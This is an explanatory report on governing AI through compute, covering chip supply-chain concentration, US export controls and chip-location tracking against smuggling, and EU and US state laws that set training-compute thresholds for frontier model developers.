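# Monitoring AI through existing compute chokepoints, or deliberately centralizing frontier AI development

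## Who controls AI computing power, and what a policy can concentrate

Companies train and run advanced AI on specialized chips, often tens of thousands at a time, in data centers that draw as much electricity as a town. This computing power is usually called "compute". A few firms design the chips, one firm in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and five American companies own most of the world's stock. Because so few companies control the supply, governments have begun to use compute to influence AI. Some policies only monitor compute, for example by requiring data centers to report their largest customers. Other proposals would concentrate control further by placing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, with one laboratory, one national project or one international body. Critics accuse AI safety advocates of favoring that kind of concentration. Assessing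 the accusation requires knowing what a given policy would concentrate and who holds it now.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

The computation used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual reference chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 20,000 H100s about two months at full speed, and longer in practice.

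Developers pay for runs of this size because more compute has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, far faster than chips became cheaper. Developers made up the difference by spending more on ever larger clusters. Most AI compute, however, goes to running finished models for users, called inference, rather than to training.

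The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but do not build them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the designs onto silicon discs called wafers, then joins the processors cut from them to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, covers wafers, packaging and memory as three critical components. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which lets Epoch AI trace them through customs records. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centers and rent them out.

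Adding up different kinds of AI chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

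| Stage | Who leads | Latest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker (2024) | Sastry and colleagues |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google and Amazon | Nvidia: over 60% of total compute (2026) | Stanford HAI |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Almost every leading AI chip (2026) | Stanford HAI |
| Advanced packaging | Plants in Taiwan | Nearly all advanced AI chips (2026) | 何 |
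| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The same five companies, often called hyperscalers, held 63% at the start of 2024. Four of them rent compute to outsiders, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers. The fifth, Meta, has no cloud division.

The concentration of chip design is harder to judge. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs, the graphics-derived chips that most developers use, at more than 90%. That figure leaves out Google's in-house TPUs, so the difference between 90% and 60% does not measure a decline. Google is a serious rival to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, TPU shipments through Google's partner Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double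 the quarter before. The Chinese firm Huawei is much further behind, producing less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. TSMC fabricates almost every leading chip, regardless of who designs it, so a government that wanted to reach all the major designers at once would do better to start with fabrication than with Nvidia.

New entrants cannot quickly add capacity at these chokepoints. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in May 2026 that chip production had become what limits the AI buildout and that extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. It concluded that this gave Washington more leverage over where each chip goes (CNAS 2026). But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth rate holds, chips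 less than a year old will make up about three fifths of all AI compute at any time. Whoever can steer new sales can therefore change who owns compute within a year or two, without redistributing the chips already in place.

AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimated American share for the first half of 2026 alone is 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models. The only figure for the European Union is a rough one. A slide in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts its share below 5%. Epoch AI's count from May 2025 gave China 15%, but it added up the performance of known clusters, while the new estimate uses trade records, so the drop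 to 10% is weak evidence that China's share has fallen.

The American share and the hyperscalers' share are both near 70% only by coincidence. The American share is based on where chips are located and the hyperscalers' share on who owns them, and American cloud companies commonly build abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it either, since customers can reach many clusters remotely through the cloud.

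### Why compute can be governed

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that explain why a regulator would focus on chips rather than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also depends on.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s consumes more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits, a grid connection and sometimes billions of dollars. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can cut off a user's access to it, whereas a published algorithm or dataset can be copied at almost no cost. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but they can't measure talent this way. Its production is concentrated, so a few firms' records cover most of the supply.

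These properties hold to different degrees. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not what runs inside it, and most large data centers do mainly ordinary computing. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large AI data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, accounted for about 27% of deployed AI compute. Inspectors could visit those sites but would still have to find the rest. Compute is also hard to quantify with a single measure. H100-equivalents rate a chip by peak arithmetic speed, but memory and the links between chips also matter a great deal when a model works as an agent. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for such work had grown 4.6 times in a year while plain compute grew 2.6 times, so a regulator with a perfect count of H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in that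 capacity.

The more serious limit is that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, four of the paper's authors, concede in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, and that some specialized models are powerful at small scale. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10²³ FLOP of training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. They argue that the most capable general models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. That supports monitoring the frontier, but it gives little reason to expect compute rules to contain a capability after the frontier has moved past it. Copies of a finished model can also run on few chips, which is why Sastry and colleagues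 consider compute more useful for governing training than use.

The paper describes three ways a government could use compute to govern AI. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute and report the biggest jobs to a regulator. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing it for university researchers. The third is enforcement, which means ensuring that rules are followed. One speculative example is a cryptographic "start switch" that would allow a risky training run only if several parties all consented.

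Heim and his co-authors did not all endorse these mechanisms, and they described many of them as barely explored. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, so readers have reason to wonder whose interests the ideas serve. The group acknowledges this and calls the suspicion healthy. They also warn that central control of compute invites abuse by both companies and officials, and they propose safeguards, including leaving small-scale computing alone.

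### Custody, ability and authority

"Compute governance" includes both policies that would spread computing power and policies that would concentrate it. For example, Sastry and colleagues list both spreading compute to poorer countries and a joint AI megaproject under allocation. The distinction between compute monitoring and deliberate centralization is clearer. Monitoring requires firms to report their chips, data centers or training runs, or to open them to inspection, but it doesn't stop anyone who could already develop AI from doing so. Deliberate centralization aims to put chips, frontier development or the authority over it in fewer hands. Some measures fit neither description. An export ban, for example, goes beyond monitoring because it denies chips to particular buyers, but its purpose may be unrelated to reducing the overall number of developers.

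A policy can concentrate three separate things under the definition of centralization. Custody is holding the hardware, ability is having the means to build a frontier model, and authority is the power to permit or stop development.

Ownership of AI chips is already partly separate from frontier AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the strongest models in the world, but as of 2026, Epoch AI finds that they mostly rent their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous stocks of chips, yet their in-house laboratories appear much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together were using fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

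Authority over AI computing power also depends on more than who physically holds it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply firms have their headquarters with where they produce. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the supply chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Hosting a firm's headquarters gives a government different options from hosting production, and Liu and Turobov stress that neither establishes control by itself.

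A policy can concentrate custody of AI chips while increasing the number of companies able to build frontier models. In a hypothetical country, ten companies own all the AI chips, and four of them have enough to train a frontier model. Parliament transfers every large cluster to a single public utility, which must rent to any qualified developer at the same price. The utility now has sole custody, but the six smaller companies can rent as much computing power as the four larger ones, so the number able to build a frontier model rises from four to ten. This result depends on the duty to rent. If the utility's managers may turn customers away, they gain authority as well as custody, because they can decide which of the ten companies build frontier models.

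Now suppose that parliament had left custody of the chips unchanged and set up a commission to approve each large training run. The same four companies could still build frontier models, but decisions that used to rest with their four separate boards would need the consent of one office. The design of that office also matters. If five parties hold keys to the shared start switch and a run needs all five, any one of them can stop a run but none can start one alone. A single regulator would hold both the power to start a run and the power to stop it.

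Four questions bring these differences out in any proposal, and the present arrangement gives a baseline for each.

1. Who holds the chips? Legal ownership counts, and so does physical possession, because the operator of a data center can cut off its users. At present both lie mostly with the hyperscalers.
2. How many organizations may train frontier models? A developer needs permission where the law demands it, and it needs enough compute. Sastry and colleagues put the number of organizations at the frontier in the tens in 2024.
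3. Who can stop a training run? The developer can, and so can the cloud company whose chips it rents. A government can stop one as far as its laws reach either of them.
4. How easily can the arrangement be undone? Repealing a reporting rule leaves chips and laboratories where they were. Splitting up a merged laboratory is far harder, since its former rivals will have lost their staff and their customers. Custody of chips falls somewhere between. With most of the world's compute less than a year old, a monopoly on hardware would thin out quickly if new chips went to other buyers, but only if the monopolist had no say over who those buyers were.

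## US export controls and the tracking of AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has used its leverage over the chip supply chain to decide who abroad may buy advanced AI chips. These export controls are the clearest example of a compute chokepoint in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs them by requiring a license for certain sales. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made abroad with American technology or software, including the advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

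### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Exporters of the best chips could apply for a license but faced a "presumption of denial", so BIS would refuse unless they showed exceptional circumstances. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models.

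Chips can also reach China through other countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to distinguish between buyers outside China. In 2024 it created a standing authorization for foreign data center operators it considered trustworthy, so that they did not need a separate license for each purchase.

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended this approach to the whole world in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into tiers and gave some of them a fixed allocation of computing power. According to the bureau's guidance, chips licensed to a company without special approval counted against the allocation of the country where it was building, so local firms without approval would have shared a national quota. Chips for companies with national or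 universal approval did not count against that quota, though companies with national approval had allocations of their own. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced models.

The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would write a replacement, but it left the old text in the regulations until November 2026. Meanwhile, the administration softened its policy toward China. On December 8, 2025, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25% fee. The same terms applied to AMD's comparable MI325X. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case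 review.

### One shipment under the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists nine certifications that an American exporter must supply to qualify for case-by-case review of a sale such as 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai.

Under the rule, the exporter must first show that the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 16,000 at 16 bits, and the H200 has the same arithmetic speed with better memory. The shipment must also leave from the United States, so chips packaged in Taiwan have to be sent there first before going to China.

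Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips meant for US customers. The total computing power of H200s exported to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the H200s supplied to US customers since the chip's launch.

The exporter must then check the Shanghai company and confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and that no party to the sale is on the relevant trade blacklists.

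Because the buyer rents out computing power, its own customers are also checked. The exporter obtains the buyer's procedures for verifying customers' identities and sends them to BIS, along with a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer must also keep barred parties from using any algorithm trained on the chips, even remotely. Unless BIS agrees, it may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license. This condition extends US authority from the chips to the models trained on them, although BIS would have great difficulty detecting a copy of the weights in China.

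The exporter also describes the physical security of the data center. Finally, an independent laboratory selects a sample of the batch and tests it to confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. After the testing, BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the license.

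The procedure is thorough up to export, but after that it depends heavily on what the buyer reports. None of the nine certifications requires anyone to verify where the chips are a year later. Few chips are now exported this way. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

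### Identity checks on cloud customers

A Chinese developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. BIS allowed this for years. The agency concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, because the provider transferred no hardware or software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

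A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this exemption. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to serving these companies. Data centers that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

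Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100s. Running at full speed, that cluster would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than frontier developers. The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked and work together, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Capacity divided this way would be better for running finished models than for training a large one, because training requires many chips in constant communication.

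To comply, operators have to learn who their customers are. The rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The duty is still tied to the chips, because BIS enforces it by licensing their export and use and has not declared all cloud rental an export. Congress may go further. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes a Remote Access Security Act that would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Shortly before the November rule, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure such capacity because they expected Washington to tighten access.

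### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Published figures on AI chip smuggling come from individual cases and do not provide an estimate of the whole trade. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. The figure appears in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) that relays NBC News.

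A larger case concerns Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies, though only some of those chips may have gone to China. House Democrats are seeking records of the government's investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

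The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, addresses what happens to chips after export. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be an electronic location check or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits catch little unless they come at random or on short notice, because a buyer who expects inspectors can move incriminating equipment first. The wording supports this concern, since "periodic" does not require surprise, though the department could still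 require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

Industry has questioned whether electronic tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. Three security companies that wrote to congressional leaders in favor of the bill have their own interest in it because they develop location technology, as 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 notes.

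As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passage but not yet law. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defense bill would also include two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips (the generation after the H200) to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML.

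Nvidia has also started its own tracking. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software locates chips by combining data from the servers with the delay in their communications (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because a signal in optical fiber travels only about 125 miles in a millisecond. If a message and its reply take one millisecond in total, the chip is at most about 60 miles from the sender. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than this limit allows, because they can only slow the reply.

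The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement to begin, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it doesn't show who is using a chip, so a location check would not flag a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was renting. Location checks can therefore supplement identity checks on customers but not replace them.

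### What the controls concentrate

These rules don't limit how many American companies may develop frontier AI, and American developers don't need BIS's permission to start a training run. The January conditions slightly help American developers by giving them priority over Chinese buyers for chips.

Abroad, the controls give the US government considerable authority over who may build a large data center. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is under an arms embargo, but the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt, and the seller only has to report their purchases. Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while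 a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips. The exemption is understandable as a precaution against smuggling, since American officials can investigate American companies more easily, but it also favors the hyperscalers.

Nvidia also favors approved buyers through its private rules. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join its monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A small operator that fails to qualify with Nvidia or with BIS has few other suppliers.

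Within the US government, this authority belongs mostly to the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change the rules without advance notice or public comment, and BIS used that power in January and November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would spread the authority a little by giving Congress 30 days to block licenses for some advanced chips. The controls are also easy to reverse on paper, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. That flexibility is a risk for a foreign company planning a data center that will take years to build, and buying capacity from an American cloud company may look safer than waiting for a license.

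### Whether the controls create a second supply chain

Critics argue that the export controls will eventually destroy the chokepoint they rely on. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they must buy from Huawei and other domestic firms. Those sales fund better Chinese chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for them instead of for Nvidia's. China could later export complete systems that no American license covers. The Trump administration used part of this reasoning in January, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that selling H200s would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

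Defenders of the controls reply that China wants its own supply chain whether or not the US sells it chips. The first months of the new policy gave them some support. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline accompanying *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). If Chinese buyers turn down American chips when they can get them, permitting the sales does little to keep China dependent. Critics can answer that China learned from more than three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and the rejection is consistent with both explanations.

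Huawei's output of AI chips is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and its suppliers will struggle to catch up without ASML's best machines. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from Introl, which sells data center services, claims that the controls have widened the gap in compute between the US and China. The gap is real, but part of it comes from American companies' enormous spending on data centers, so it does not measure the effect of the controls. Defenders of the controls have the better case for the next few years, because no other supply chain yet approaches Nvidia's scale. Over a longer period the critics' case is stronger, because a mature Chinese industry would give the world more suppliers, and Washington could no longer use export licenses to track or restrict most AI chips.

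## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law, and whether they keep new firms out

Export controls restrict who may buy chips. Other laws place duties on developers according to how much computation they use to train a model. The training-compute threshold is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) at which those duties begin. So far the duties are mostly testing, publishing and reporting, and they do not limit how many companies may train a large model. Critics argue that they reduce the number anyway, because new companies, unlike established ones, can't afford the lawyers and evaluators.

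### The thresholds in force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the requirement covered only models above the frontier at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ FLOP, and heavier duties. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of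 their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

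A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased models. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to these large developers, so a smaller one that skipped its report would break the law without risking that fine.

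New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. The legislature rewrote it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement disclosing its identity, owners and contacts and pays a share of the regulator's costs. California has no such requirement. This is more like registering a business than getting a license, because the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe.

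Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in July 2026, also puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). These developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first among the state laws. The three states' laws are otherwise very similar, according to the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

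| Law | Training compute | Heavier duties | Time to report a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No revenue tier | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
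| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Congress may still replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft that would override state laws on model development for three years. On July 23 they introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would keep the 10²⁶ threshold and bar states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Senate negotiators then drafted a third version, which would also let the federal government block unsafe models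 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals has become law.

### From the size of a model to its legal duties

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For each token of training text (a word or part of one), the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Total training FLOP is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

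Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the developer has only the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models, such as documentation. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total rises to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold but only about a third of California's. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

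Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. If all the parameters had been active, the total would have been 6 × 10²⁵.

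Training the 400-billion-parameter model would cost $75 million if each H100 rents for $3 an hour. An H100 that achieves 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needs 25 million chip-hours, or three and a half months on ten thousand chips. At the same rental price, a run exactly at the EU threshold costs about $21 million and one at California's threshold about $208 million.

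### How many models and companies the laws cover

Published counts of the models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, reported in April 2026 that Epoch AI's database listed 12 notable models. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30, citing Epoch AI through another outlet. The two figures probably use different definitions, because developers are unlikely to have released that many large models in a few weeks. It is clearer that the number is rising, since Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold within months.

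*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects much larger numbers, with median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. It also projects that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before. According to the paper, this could strain regulators as well as developers.

The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer may release several large models a year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with the five to ten largest companies, but he assumed that governments would raise the threshold as the frontier advanced. So far neither the EU nor California has done so, even though a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer exceptional. The world's AI chips could together complete one in about four hours at 40% of peak speed,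 if they could all be connected.

### Whether compliance keeps new firms out

One argument that thresholds protect incumbents is that many compliance costs are fixed. A start-up has to run many of the same dangerous-capability tests as Google and write many of the same documents, with far less revenue to pay for them. Belfield replies that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on a frontier model. He does not measure this cost, but reasons that organizations that can afford the compute can also afford the scrutiny.

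A rough calculation suggests that the reply is more convincing for large training runs than for small ones. Suppose compliance takes twenty full-time employees at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 3% of the compute rental bill for a run at California's threshold, 8% for the 400-billion-parameter model, and almost 30% for a run right at the EU threshold. The real shares would be lower, since developers also pay for failed experiments and for researchers. Security costs could raise them again. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, and protecting model weights from a capable thief costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

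The burden also grows if a threshold stays fixed while computation gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $5 million by the end of 2030, and twenty compliance employees would cost more than the run. Such a model might be far behind the frontier by then, but a company that built one to translate legal documents could still owe duties that the EU wrote for the most dangerous systems. The company could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but preparing that case also costs money.

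The Commission can raise the threshold but has moved slowly. It listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

California's legislators responded to this objection while drafting SB 53. In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue floor of $100 million to the definition of a large developer to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September legislators had raised the floor to $500 million. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to a later analysis from the California State Assembly (2025). A developer just above the floor would spend 1.2% of its revenue on the hypothetical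 $6 million compliance team. Developers below it must produce a report that a few employees could write in a week, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Under these laws, chip rental costs are a much greater obstacle to a new firm than compliance costs.

Revenue floors leave a gap in safety regulation. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so it could train one of the world's most powerful models and face only the lighter duties. Legislators accepted this gap to protect start-ups, and it will matter more if well-funded laboratories keep their best models for internal use instead of selling access.

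Firms that modify other developers' models face more legal uncertainty. A start-up may download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and adapt it with a tiny fraction of the original compute. California counts both the original training run and later modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the adapted copy could qualify as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that another company's training does not count against the start-up. This is the more natural reading, though a cautious start-up would still pay for legal advice to confirm it.

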